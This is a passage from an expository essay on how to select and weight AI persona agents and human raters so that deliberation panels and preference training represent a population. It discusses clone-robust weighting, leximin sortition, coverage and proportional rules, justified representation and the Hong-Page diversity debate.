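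Even if the statistics supply the right number of people of each age and region, the model invents the other details. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, had five models invent people to fit answers to personality questionnaires. All five tended to invent young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners with centrist or progressive politics. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes simulations of US presidential elections using personas with increasing amounts of model-written detail. The simulated electorate moved further left with each addition, until every state voted Democratic in the 2024 simulation. The 2016 and 2020 simulations also moved left, and the personas with the least invented material came closest to the real results. Adding a rich life story to make a persona more lifelike may therefore make the pool less representative.

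Generated pools can also contain unintended near-duplicates. Two of the Korean personas with the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of options on a survey question 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with only 4 to 8 percent for two real respondents from the same group. The 640 descriptions therefore contain far fewer than 640 outlooks. The model determines which outlooks are repeated, so in effect it has split some profiles and not others before the designer runs any lottery.

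### Roles and doctrines

The remaining kind of pool is a list of personas that the designer writes. The examples in *Plurals* include a human resources manager, a public relations representative told to protect the company's image, and a new employee who is unsure about the job. The parent, pharmacist and school nurse in the chatbot company example are also personas of this kind. Such a list isn't based on a count of real people, so the designer chooses both the personas and how much weight each one gets. The most serious bias comes from leaving perspectives out. A lottery over the three roles in *Plurals* would give each an equal chance but could never select a trade union, because none is on the list.

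An agent can also stand for a doctrine. The best-known example is the moral parliament, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for people who are unsure which ethical theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns to its being true. Someone who is 60 percent confident in utilitarianism and 40 percent confident in Kantian ethics would give utilitarianism six of ten seats and Kantian ethics four.

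Allocating seats by credence protects this parliament against splitting. If she later distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism, they share her 60 percent and still have six seats in total. If she had instead given every theory on her list the same number of seats, the distinction would have raised utilitarianism from five seats to 6.7. But credences belong to a particular person, so a company that fills its panel according to its designer's credences represents the designer's views.

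### Two repairs that disagree

Moral parliaments suggest a general fix, which is to give each profile a weight and divide that weight whenever the profile is split. For a panel that represents the public, the natural weight is the number of people who hold the outlook, so P has a weight of 900 and Q has 100. If the designer splits P into nine versions, they share the 900, and P keeps its nine seats however many versions there are. A quota of nine seats for holders of P has the same effect.

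However, setting weights requires a count of the people each agent represents, and any errors in the survey carry over into that count. Roles such as the human resources manager have no obvious count. Nine copies of P may also waste seats if they all make the same argument. The company could instead seat P and Q once each and give P nine votes and Q one. Both outlooks would then always be heard, and the more common one would still win a vote. However, a single agent would have to speak for 900 people who may not agree on everything.

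The other repair is to merge near-duplicates. Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of an existing option does not change the winner. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, applied this idea to training language models on people's comparisons of answers. They showed that near-identical answers in the data can substantially change what the standard method learns. A version of the method that gives less weight to answers resembling others avoids the problem.

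Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, give a formula for sharing weight between items that are similar but not identical. Each item has a ball of radius r around it. Every point inside at least one ball contributes the same amount of weight, which is split equally among the items within distance r of that point. An item's final weight is its share of the total.

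Suppose the profiles lie on a line, with two versions of P one unit apart and Q a long way off. If r is 1, each ball covers two units, and the two P balls overlap for one unit. Each version of P then gets 1 + ½ = 1.5 votes and Q gets 2, so P has 3 of the 5 votes, or six of the ten seats. If r is 0.5, the balls don't overlap and P gets 6.7 seats. If r is 5, they overlap almost completely and P gets 5.2. The radius determines whether two descriptions count as one outlook or two. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave both the radius and the measure of distance to whoever applies the method.

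Berriaud and Wattenhofer also proved that some reasonable requirements conflict. If one profile stands alone and three others lie close together, it seems fair for the cluster to share half the weight, as a single profile in its place would get half. If the three are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two look like copies, so they should get 1/8 each and the third should get 1/4. As the cluster shrinks, these two arrangements become almost indistinguishable, yet they still require different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the requirement that a cluster's total weight stay fixed, and require only that adding a copy not change the weights of distant profiles.

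The bigger difficulty is that merging and weighting give opposite answers to the original question. With nine near-copies of P, merging gives P and Q about five seats each, while population weights give P nine and Q one. Both repairs stop the designer from gaining seats by rewording a profile, so the splitting problem is no reason to prefer either. As with representativeness and diversity, the choice depends on the panel's job. Population weights suit a panel that votes, while merging suits one that only collects arguments.

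Merging should apply to descriptions, not to people. Berriaud and Wattenhofer, who were working on benchmarks, point out that equal treatment matters enormously for voters but not for test questions. A profile is more like a test question. The 900 people who hold P are voters, and merging their records because they agree would take four seats from them.

### Leximin with human raters

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies leximin directly in AI, but to select human raters rather than agents. Developers often train chatbots by having raters choose between two answers, then adjusting the model to make the preferred answer more likely. The raters are usually whoever signed up. The paper's method, Democratic Preference Optimization, treats them as a pool of volunteers and selects among them as the organizers of an assembly would.

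The pool was the 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records their demographics and choices. Sana and colleagues set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share could deviate from its target by up to a tenth of that target. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

They then used the leximin lottery in two ways. One was to draw a single panel and train only on its members' choices. The other was to keep everyone's choices and weight each rater by her selection probability. A short proof shows that the two are equal in expectation. Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the raters' choices. Let L(i) be the average loss on rater i's choices, so that a rater who made 200 choices counts no more than one who made 20.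 For a panel of k people, the loss is the sum of its members' L(i) divided by k. Averaging over the lottery gives

expected panel loss = (1/k) × sum of π(i) × L(i) over all raters i

because rater i's loss counts whenever she is on the panel, which happens with probability π(i). The right-hand side is the weighted loss. For the eight volunteers and two seats of the earlier example, maximin would give d a weight of 0.3 and everyone else 0.1.

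Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes, up to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained models on the full pool without weights and on a US subset that came with the dataset. They tested the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times. The table gives the results for the largest model size. A score of 4 means a model's answer always ranked first of the five, and 0 means it always ranked last.

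| Training data | Raters | Choices | Average uses of each choice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 1.49 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Single panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

In direct comparisons, the model trained on the single panel beat the one trained on the full pool 61.8 percent of the time. The weighted model beat it 52.0 percent of the time. Both margins are larger than chance variation between questions would explain. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

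One reason for caution is that an automated judge ranked the answers. GPT-5.2's five rankings agreed well with one another, which shows that the model is consistent but not that people would rank the answers the same way. A second reason is that only 56 of the 145 panel members were recorded as US raters, while 27 were from the UK and most of the rest were from elsewhere. The quotas matched American demographics but did not include country. This is another case of the omitted-attribute problem, since a British Protestant with a degree could fill the place of an American one.

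### Why one panel beat the weighted pool

The single panel did much better than the weighting, which is surprising given the proof. But the proof concerns the average loss over all possible panels for a fixed model, so it doesn't imply that training on one particular panel will produce the same model as training on the weighted pool. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel and used it for every model size, so it may have been a lucky one. Their margins of error reflect only variation in the questions and rankings, so they can't rule this out.

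The amount of data may also have affected the ranking. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, so they saw each of the panel's choices about 20 times and each of the full pool's about twice. The two smallest datasets ranked first and second, and they also changed the models more. To check whether these larger changes explained the ranking, Sana and colleagues retrained on those two datasets with fewer steps, until the changes were of similar size. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. However, training still used each of the panel's choices about a dozen times, so a difference in repetition remained.

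Their explanation is that leximin protects people with rare combinations of attributes and treats identical raters alike. That could explain the panel's lead over the US subset, but not its lead over the weighted pool, because the weights come from the same lottery.

The weighted training may have worked less well because the program rescaled the weights within each small batch of choices. A batch of mostly low-weight raters therefore influenced the model as much as a batch of mostly high-weight ones. This weakened the weighting and meant that the training only approximated the loss in the proof.

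The obvious control would be to train on 145 randomly drawn raters and on several leximin panels. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 61.8 percent comes from the quotas and how much from using a small set of raters. The weighted pool is a cleaner comparison because it has the same choices and number of steps as the full pool, and its advantage is two points above an even split. Part of that advantage may be unrelated to demographics, because the weighting also stopped prolific raters from counting more than others. The evidence for using leximin in training is therefore promising but still limited.

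### Juries that the user composes

An older system, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), lets its user choose the composition of the panel. It was designed for moderating online comments, where raters often disagree about what is toxic. It trains a model to predict how each of 17,280 individual raters would judge a new comment, whereas the usual practice of training on the majority's label hides the minority's view. The user specifies a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals, and the program fills the seats at random with raters who fit.

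The lottery therefore only chooses among people within a category, and the user decides how many seats each category gets. In the example of P and Q, the user would have to enter nine and one, or five and five. Gordon and colleagues see this as an advantage, because every classifier reflects somebody's judgments and the person who deploys it ought to say whose. Setting the seat numbers also lets the user favour a side.

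Sixteen moderators of online communities composed juries in an evaluation. Their juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members, which changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. Many moderators deliberately gave more seats to groups that the comments targeted. Neither weighting by population nor treating all profiles equally would have allocated seats according to who was affected.

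The program can also look for the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict. This would be useful for an AI panel, because if moving one seat from P to Q changes the recommendation, the result depends on how the designer counted profiles. However, the jurors in this system never talk to one another, so a new composition only changes the votes. In a panel that deliberates, it could also change what the other members say.

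### Running many panels

Jury learning samples many juries with the same composition, takes the median verdict, and reports how many juries disagreed with it. For example, it might report that 85 percent of juries found a comment toxic and 15 percent did not. An AI deliberation panel can do the same, but this takes more computation because each sampled panel needs its own discussion.

Averaging over many panels makes the result depend much less on who happens to be drawn. A panel of ten drawn at random from the 1,000 includes one person who holds Q on average, but about 35 percent of such panels include nobody who does. A company that convenes one panel might therefore never hear objections from people who hold Q, whereas if it convenes 100, it will almost certainly hear them in dozens of discussions.

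Running many panels also lets the chatbot company rotate seats. An opinion held by 5 percent of people is due 0.3 of a seat on a panel of six, so the company can seat it in exactly three of every ten panels. If the company instead drew each panel independently, with the same 30 percent chance of including the opinion, all ten would leave it out about 3 percent of the time.

Rotation gives a small group a voice, but the group may still have no influence on the final decision. If the company adopts whatever most panels recommend, an opinion present in three panels out of ten can change the recommendations of all three and still be outvoted by the other seven. The company should therefore compare the panels that included the opinion with those that did not. An objection that changes the recommendation whenever somebody raises it is worth knowing about, even if most panels never heard it.

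The company should report how much the panels' conclusions varied as well as what most panels concluded. If 85 percent of 200 panels recommend the same rule, the margin of error from the draw is about five percentage points. Some disagreement between panels will come from randomness in the language model rather than from who was on the panel. Running each panel several times separates the two, because variation between runs of the same panel can't be due to its membership.

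Running more panels doesn't correct errors that the agents share. Gordon and colleagues note that taking the median over many juries protects against mistakes about a few jurors, but much less against mistakes that affect most of them. If every persona in the pool leans left because the same model wrote its life story, a thousand panels may agree almost perfectly and still misrepresent the public.

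## Diversity, coverage and proportional representation

A lottery suits a designer who wants to treat candidates fairly. When the candidates are profiles, the designer can also pick the panel directly, but then needs a rule for comparing panels. The obvious rules select different panels even in a very simple case.

Suppose the chatbot company asks 100 people how freely its chatbot should answer teenagers' questions about medication, and places their answers on a scale. Sixty people are at 0 and want the chatbot to refuse (outlook A). Thirty are at 4 and would allow general information (B). Nine are at 6 and would also allow advice on doses (C), and one is at 20 and wants no restrictions (D). The panel has three seats.

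To maximise diversity, the company can make the smallest distance between any two members as large as possible. That selects A, C and D, whose closest pair is 6 apart. If it wants coverage, it can minimise the average distance from each of the 100 people to the nearest panel member. That selects A, B and C. Ninety-nine people then have a member at their exact position and the one person at D is 14 away from C, so the average is 14/100 = 0.14.

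Allocating seats proportionally produces a different panel. The exact shares are 1.8 seats for A, 0.9 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.03 for D. Under the largest-remainder method, each outlook first gets the whole seats in its share, so A gets one. The other two seats go to the outlooks with the largest remaining fractions, B with 0.9 and A with 0.8, so the panel is A, A and B.

The company could minimise the largest distance instead of the average. {A, B, D} and {A, C, D} tie under this rule, but {A, B, D} has the smaller average distance.

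| Panel | Closest pair | Average distance to nearest member | Largest distance to nearest member | Position of middle member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 6 | 0.60 | 2 | 6 |
| A, B, D | 4 | 0.18 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 0.14 | 14 | 4 |
| A, A, B | 0 | 0.34 | 16 | 0 |

Maximum diversity protects unusual outlooks however few people hold them, but here it drops the 30 people at B because they are too close to C. It is also sensitive to bad data. If D had clicked through the survey at random, her answers might well be unlike everyone else's, and the rule would give her a seat for that reason.

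Average coverage depends on both how many people hold a view and how far they stand from the panel. Leaving out C would add 2 points of distance for each of nine people, or 18 in total, while leaving out D would add 14 for one person, so C gets the third seat. D would get it instead if she stood beyond 24 on the scale, if a second person shared her view, or if the company averaged squared distances, since 14² is 196 and 9 × 2² is only 36. The seemingly technical choice between distances and squared distances therefore determines whether anyone on the panel argues for lifting the restrictions.

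Proportional allocation preserves the groups' relative sizes but leaves out C and D. The two approaches would differ more with a fourth seat. Coverage would give it to D, reducing the average distance to 0, whereas the largest-remainder method would give it to a third member of A.

### Choosing agents by coverage

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, use average coverage to choose language-model agents. They start with people's recorded answers to a set of questions and turn each person into a list of numbers, one per answer. They do the same for each agent after it has answered the same questions, so an agent's position depends on how it responds and not on the wording of its profile. The representation gap of a set of agents L is

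g(L) = (1/n) × sum over all n people of the distance to the nearest agent in L

which is the average distance in the table above.

Finding the set with the smallest gap is NP-hard, so a natural shortcut is to add agents one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the gap most. In the example, this greedy method starts with A, which leaves a gap of 1.94. Adding B would reduce the gap to 0.34, C to 0.74 and D to 1.74, so it adds B. It then adds C, which reduces the gap to 0.14, the smallest possible for three seats.

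Greedy selection works because coverage has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Adding an agent to a panel never improves coverage more than adding it to a subset of that panel. Adding C to A alone reduces the gap by 1.20, but adding C to A and B reduces it by only 0.20, because B is already close to most of the same people.

Diminishing returns also guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible improvement. At every step, at least one member of the best panel of M agents would close at least 1/M of the remaining shortfall, so the greedy pick closes at least that much. After M picks, at most (1 − 1/M)ᴹ of the initial shortfall is left, which is always less than 1/e.

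This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Nguyen and colleagues measure improvement from an empty panel, whose gap they set higher than any possible distance. If we set that gap at 21 in the example, the best panel improves on it by 20.86. With three seats, the guarantee rises to 70 percent of that improvement, which still allows a final gap of 6.3. Three copies of A leave a gap of only 1.94. The case for greedy selection therefore rests mainly on how it performs in practice.

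To test it on opinions, Nguyen and colleagues used 500 respondents to a Pew survey of Americans with 77 questions about politics. They used 40 questions to choose the agents and the other 37 to test them. Each agent was a language model given a few recorded answers and told to respond as the person who had given them. The 40 questions supplied 20,000 answers, and there are about 1.3 trillion ways to choose three of them. Two of their methods therefore build only one candidate agent per respondent, from that person's own answers, and then select greedily among the 500 candidates. One of these methods searches for the answers that make the agent respond most like the person. This took more than three hours per agent, compared with about three minutes when the answers were a random sample of the person's own.

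On the 37 new questions, the agents chosen this way matched the respondents more closely than randomly selected agents did. They also did better than agents produced by clustering, which sorted people into as many groups as there were seats and built one agent from each group's answers. Clustering did no better than random selection.

Nguyen and colleagues give exact errors for two other tests, each with ten agents. One used 50 real pupils' answers to maths questions, and the other used 100 simulated people's descriptions of their reactions to paintings. The maths results in the table are averages over six language models. The method in the last row builds each agent by repeatedly adding the recorded answer, from anyone, that most reduces the gap.

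| Method | Error, maths pupils | Error, simulated art annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| One agent per cluster | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| One candidate per person, chosen carefully, then greedy | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Greedy, answer by answer | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The gains are real but small. An error of 0.38 in maths means that on 38 percent of the 20 test questions, either the pupil or the nearest agent was right and the other was wrong. The better methods improve on this by less than one question out of the 20, and for one of the six models the careful per-person method only matched random selection. The measure also pairs each pupil with whichever agent is nearest on the test questions, which makes every method look better than it is. The art test is weak evidence about real people because its annotators were language models with invented personalities.

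Giving each cluster one seat also ignores how many people are in it, as happened in *The Deliberative Deficit*. In the 100-person example, k-means would put B and C together, so groups of 60, 39 and 1 would get one seat each. Average coverage accounts for how many people hold each position when filling seats, but not afterwards, so the A on the panel of A, B and C has one vote although she stands for 60 people.

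### Justified representation

A panel of k members for n people has one seat for every n/k of them. Justified representation, a standard from voting theory, sets a minimum based on this ratio. If at least n/k people all accept the same candidate, then at least one of them must accept somebody on the panel.

In the example n/k is 33.3, so the 60 people at A have a claim. The 30 at B are too few on their own, but if people at B and C would accept each other as representatives, they form a group of 39 and also have a claim. Either a B or a C can satisfy it. The one person at D has no claim, however far she is from the others. All four panels in the first table pass. A panel of three As fails, and so does a panel of B, C and D, because it leaves out the majority.

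The result depends on whom people would accept. If everyone accepted anybody within 4 points, the 60 people at A would accept a B, and the panel of B, C and D would pass. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) avoids setting such a cut-off. In its version, a group can object to a panel if some candidate outside the panel would serve every member of the group better than the panel serves the group's best-served member. The panel's score is the size of the largest group with an objection, divided by n/k. A panel passes if its score is below 1, and a lower score is better.

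For the panel A, C, D, the largest such group is the 30 people at B, who would all prefer a B, so the panel scores 30/33.3 = 0.9 and only just passes. The panels A, B, D and A, A, B both score 0.27, because the nine people at C would rather have a C. The panel A, B, C scores 0.03. Three As score 1.17, because the 39 people at B and C object together.

De and colleagues used this score to audit 12 sessions of deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens discuss an issue and put questions to experts. Participants proposed between 48 and 293 questions per session, and a moderator chose 7 to 11 of them. In six of the sessions, the moderator's choice failed justified representation. The worst score was 2.23, in a session where the moderator chose 11 of 293 questions. By this measure, one of the rejected questions would have served about 60 of the proposers better than any question the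 moderator chose.

De and colleagues then tried two alternatives. The first, a program that searched the proposals for the set with the lowest (best) score, got between 0.24 and 0.53. It was bound to do well because it minimised the score directly, but its choices also scored well when De and colleagues measured similarity with other language models. The second was to have GPT-4o write summary questions. Its average set failed in three sessions, but the best of 100 sets equalled or beat the search program in six. This is possible because a new question can combine several people's concerns.

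De and colleagues assumed that people prefer questions similar to their own and used a language model to measure the similarity, without asking participants which questions they wanted. The moderators may also have had good reasons to prefer other questions, such as whether the experts could answer them. Still, a designer could run the same check on any AI panel, using the survey respondents as the population, and publish the size of the largest group with an objection.

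A panel can satisfy justified representation without being proportional. Suppose the company expands its panel to ten seats, so that each seat corresponds to ten people, and people accept only members at their own position. Justified representation then requires only one A and one B, so the other eight seats could go to Cs. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) discusses balanced justified representation, a stricter version that prevents this. It assigns every person to one panel member and gives all members equal numbers of people. With only one A on the panel, 50 of the 60 people at A would be assigned to a member at another position, and a group of ten is already large enough to object. The panel therefore needs six As and, by the same reasoning, three Bs, which leaves one seat over.

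The balanced version comes from work by Fish and colleagues on generative social choice, in which a language model writes the options and helps choose among them. They aim for a short list of statements that meets the balanced standard against every statement anyone could have written, not just those participants proposed. A designer could use the same idea to write profiles for a panel, although a profile written by a model for 33 people may not match any of them very closely.

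Hafid and colleagues compared several rules for selecting from statements that Americans had written about the right to protest, counting how many participants approved of none of the selected statements. When only two or three statements were selected on the two most controversial questions, a rule that combined balanced representation with a preference for varied statements usually left out the fewest people. Choosing the most popular statements was no better than choosing at random. With somewhat more statements, a rule that aimed only at variety sometimes left out fewer people than the rules based on justified representation. A formal guarantee protects large groups from the worst outcome but doesn't ensure the best result on average.

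A lottery can also aim for proportional panels, as Ebadian and Micha's method does. When opinions lie on a single scale, a simpler procedure has a similar effect. The company could line up the 100 people by opinion, cut the line into three equal parts and draw one person from each. Everyone then has a 3 percent chance of being selected, every panel includes an A, and at least one seat always goes to a B, C or D. A plain lottery gives everyone the same chance but selects three As about 21 percent of the time.

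### Whether diverse panels reason better

So far, the reason for including varied outlooks has been that people deserve representation. Another argument is that a diverse group finds better answers. Its best-known source is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

In one simulation, agents searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each agent followed a rule such as (1, 4, 11), which meant looking 1 place ahead, then 4, then 11. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of the three places had one. The agents in a group took turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck. When agents could look up to 20 places ahead, there were 6,840 possible agents. The ten that did best alone reached an average value of 93.5 as a group, while ten chosen at random reached 96.1.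 The best agents had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The advantage of random selection shrank in larger groups. When agents could look up to 12 places ahead, it was 2.0 points for groups of ten and 0.9 for groups of 20.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. It assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that for every other solution some agent would move on from it, and that one agent is better than all the rest. If the pool of agents is big enough, a large enough group drawn from it at random then beats an equally large group of its best performers.

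The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that this result means little. If there are six agents, one for each face of a die, 50 throws will almost certainly include all six. In 10,000 throws, the best agent will almost certainly come up at least 50 times, so the "50 best" are 50 copies of it. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every available agent with copies of a single one, and it assumes that copies add nothing. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, because an agent may move between solutions of equal value, so a group can keep moving without improving. The theorem can be repaired by assuming that no two solutions have the same value. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to political arguments based on the theorem, while accepting that diversity matters.

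The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and Thompson reproduced it. But when she built groups of ten with the highest possible diversity score, every one of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. This is evidence against choosing the members who differ most, as the rule that selects A, C and D does, when the aim is to get the best reasoning. The groups may have done worse partly because the score compares search rules entry by entry. It counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both search the same distances ahead.

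Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on the problem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to search more widely than groups of experts when there are many possible search rules and the landscape is rugged, with good and bad solutions close together. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

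The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, uses the idea to defend sortition. She argues that, other things being equal, including more people makes a group smarter, and that because an assembly has limited seats, its members should be chosen at random. Landemore recommends random selection rather than the greatest possible diversity, so Thompson's finding about maximally diverse groups doesn't count against her argument.

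Benson raises more serious objections to her argument in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*. He criticises the model's "oracle assumption", which is that any agent can look up the value of any solution, so the group always recognises an improvement when somebody proposes one. A panel discussing teenagers and medication can't look up the value of a proposal in this way. Benson also argues that adding more ways of thinking brings diminishing returns, and that diversity alone cannot cope with the complexity of political problems.

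*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem can't apply to a choice between two options. Suppose the options are a good rule and a bad one. An agent that starts with the good rule keeps it. The theorem requires some agent to switch from the bad rule to the good one. That agent would then find the best solution from any starting point, which the theorem rules out. If the company only asks whether its chatbot should answer or refuse, the theorem gives it no reason to prefer a diverse panel.

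Hong and Page's agents search in different ways but all want the same thing, whereas A and D differ in what they would count as a good rule. This is the biggest difference between the model and a panel of value profiles. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns against applying conclusions about one kind of diversity to another, because different concepts of diversity often rest on different justifications. A teenager's profile may well raise a problem that a pharmacist's profile would miss, but that has to be tested on the profiles themselves.

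Tests with language models have mostly addressed a different question. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had groups of agents answer multiple-choice exam questions and combined their rankings using various voting rules. Groups generally did better than a single agent, and three agents were enough for an improvement under most voting rules, but some models gained little or nothing. Zhao and colleagues varied the voting rule but not the agents' outlooks, so the gains may simply come from having several attempts at each question.

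A fair test of whether varied outlooks help would compare six agents with different profiles against six copies of one agent without a profile, using the same amount of computation and questions with known answers. If all the agents run on the same model, the profiles may change their priorities without giving them any new knowledge or methods. The varied panel would then do no better on those questions, although it might still raise more considerations on a question of policy.

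### Listing considerations and making decisions

For a panel that only has to list considerations, minimising the largest distance is the most suitable of these rules. It selects A, B and D, so nobody is more than 2 points from a member, and the average distance is only 0.04 above the minimum. Near-copies of a profile cause the splitting problem when every profile counts equally, but they do no harm here because a copy brings the panel no closer to anyone. The company should first check that D's answers are genuine, since this rule also gives seats to outliers.

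The same choice of members would be hard to defend if the panel makes the decision. Suppose the members vote and settle on the middle position. A panel of A, A and B would choose 0, which 60 of the 100 people want. Panels of A, B, C and A, B, D would both choose 4, and a panel of A, C, D would choose 6, which nine people want. On that last panel, two members who represent ten people can outvote one who represents 60.

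The members might instead compromise on the average of their positions. The population's average position is 1.94. The panel A, A, B comes closest with 1.33, followed by A, B, C with 3.33, while the two panels that include D average 8 or more. Proportional seats are therefore the better rule for this panel under either procedure, assuming the agents keep their positions as they talk. All four panels satisfy justified representation, so it is a useful check but too weak to choose between them.

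A larger panel reduces the conflict but does not remove it. With ten seats, the largest-remainder method gives A six, B three and C one, so only D is left without a seat. A quota could reserve a seat for her, but she would then have ten times her share of the vote.

The company could avoid this by using two panels. The first, chosen for coverage, would list the considerations, and the second, with proportional seats, would read the list and decide. D's argument would then reach the people's representatives, though D would not have a vote.

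A simulation in *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for working in two stages. Its agents are simple programs, not language models, and each starts with a random selection of reasons for and against a proposition. Each reason has a strength, and the side with the greater total strength is correct. In one version, all the agents share reasons in a single group. In the other, they talk in small groups, then one representative from each group takes the strongest reasons collected there into a discussion with the other representatives.

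The two-stage version often did as well as the single group or better, although the representatives were no cleverer than anyone else. Berger and colleagues attribute this to filtering reasons by strength and to the fresh start in the second stage, which breaks up entrenched beliefs. But their agents all agree on which side a reason supports and how strong it is, and A and D would not. If the company let the majority judge which considerations were strong enough to pass on, D's would probably be dropped first. The listing panel should therefore pass on every distinct objection and leave the weighing to the panel that decides.

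## Whether seated agents voice their profiles, and how much influence each has

Proportional seats only help if the agents argue for the positions the company assigned them. Suppose the company seats A, A and B, but the agent assigned B argues, like the A agents, that the chatbot should refuse teenagers' questions. Then no agent argues for B, even though B has a seat.

The company can detect this by asking each agent for its position before the discussion and comparing the answer with what B's supporters think. It should ask again afterwards, because an agent may state the right position at first and then abandon it during the discussion. It also needs to know whether the agent affected the recommendation, since an agent can argue for B throughout without changing the result.

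### Starting positions

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested its 640 Korean personas on eight questions from two national surveys. Each question offered a choice between two policies, such as stricter enforcement of environmental law and voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. Six models answered in character between August and October 2026. The results therefore apply to recent systems, although the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning.

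For each demographic group, the researchers compared the personas' answers with those of real Koreans. The average difference for the main model, GPT-6-sol, was 29 percentage points. The personas also agreed with each other far more than real people did. For example, 98 percent of them wanted looser income limits on housing loans, compared with 53 percent of the people surveyed.

A demographic quota can only balance opinions if the simulated groups differ in the same direction as the real ones, and here the personas did no better than chance. In 110 comparisons between two groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. Real Koreans over 60 were slightly more likely to favor strict environmental enforcement than those under 30, at 53 percent compared with 49 percent. Among the personas, the over-60s were the least likely of any age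 group to favor it, at 32 percent, so adding more of them would have lowered the panel's support for enforcement instead of raising it.

Adding detail beyond four demographic facts hardly helped. On average across questions, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points from the population's when it had no persona, 30 when it had four demographic facts and 31 when it had a full life story. The other five models were 23 to 31 points away when given full life stories.

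Agents based on records of real people did better on one measure. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The Korean researchers built 498 agents per model from respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Where two groups of respondents differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because party is a good guide to attitudes to nuclear power. But the agents' overall level of support was usually wrong. Of the real panel members who took a side, 57 percent wanted to resume construction, compared with 29 to 89 percent of the agents, depending on the model.

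The study also retested a 2025 finding by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that models used in place of people flatten identity groups, making a group's members too alike. GPT-6-sol still does this, as the near-duplicates among its personas showed, but the older GPT-4.1-mini was worse. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini personas from the same demographic group gave identical answers 51 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the question, compared with just under half for GPT-6-sol.

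*The Deliberative Deficit* measured how similar the agents within a panel were, using 1,980 runs with five agents each on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The agents rated statements about the topic and ranked policies. Without personas, the average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5, roughly a third of the distance between assembly members. Mixing models from different companies raised the agents' average to only 9.5. In a smaller pilot, the value profiles built from clusters of real members raised it above the human level. A designer who checks only that the agents disagree will therefore not notice when they disagree too much.

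The pilot checked each profile by having a second model read it and guess which five statements it was based on. A profile passed if the model correctly identified at least three of them and whether the cluster agreed or disagreed with them. The 15 profiles needed about six attempts each. Passing shows that a profile describes its cluster clearly, but not that an agent with that profile will answer as the cluster's members did.

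How a system learns a person's views also matters. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent writes opinions and ranks proposals for its user. The average similarity between two opinions on the same topic was 0.745 (out of a maximum of 1) when agents wrote from a stored memory of what users had told them, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more distinctive views. Still, the gap is a reason to ask people about the specific question instead of relying on a general profile.

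Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) did not treat similar answers as a problem. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, they had five jurors, all running on GPT-4-Turbo, read a debate and choose the better of two chatbot answers. The jurors included an ethics professor, an environmental activist and a business owner. Pairs of jurors agreed 89.5 percent of the time on average, which Harrasse and colleagues read as a sign that the personas were complementary and not contradictory.

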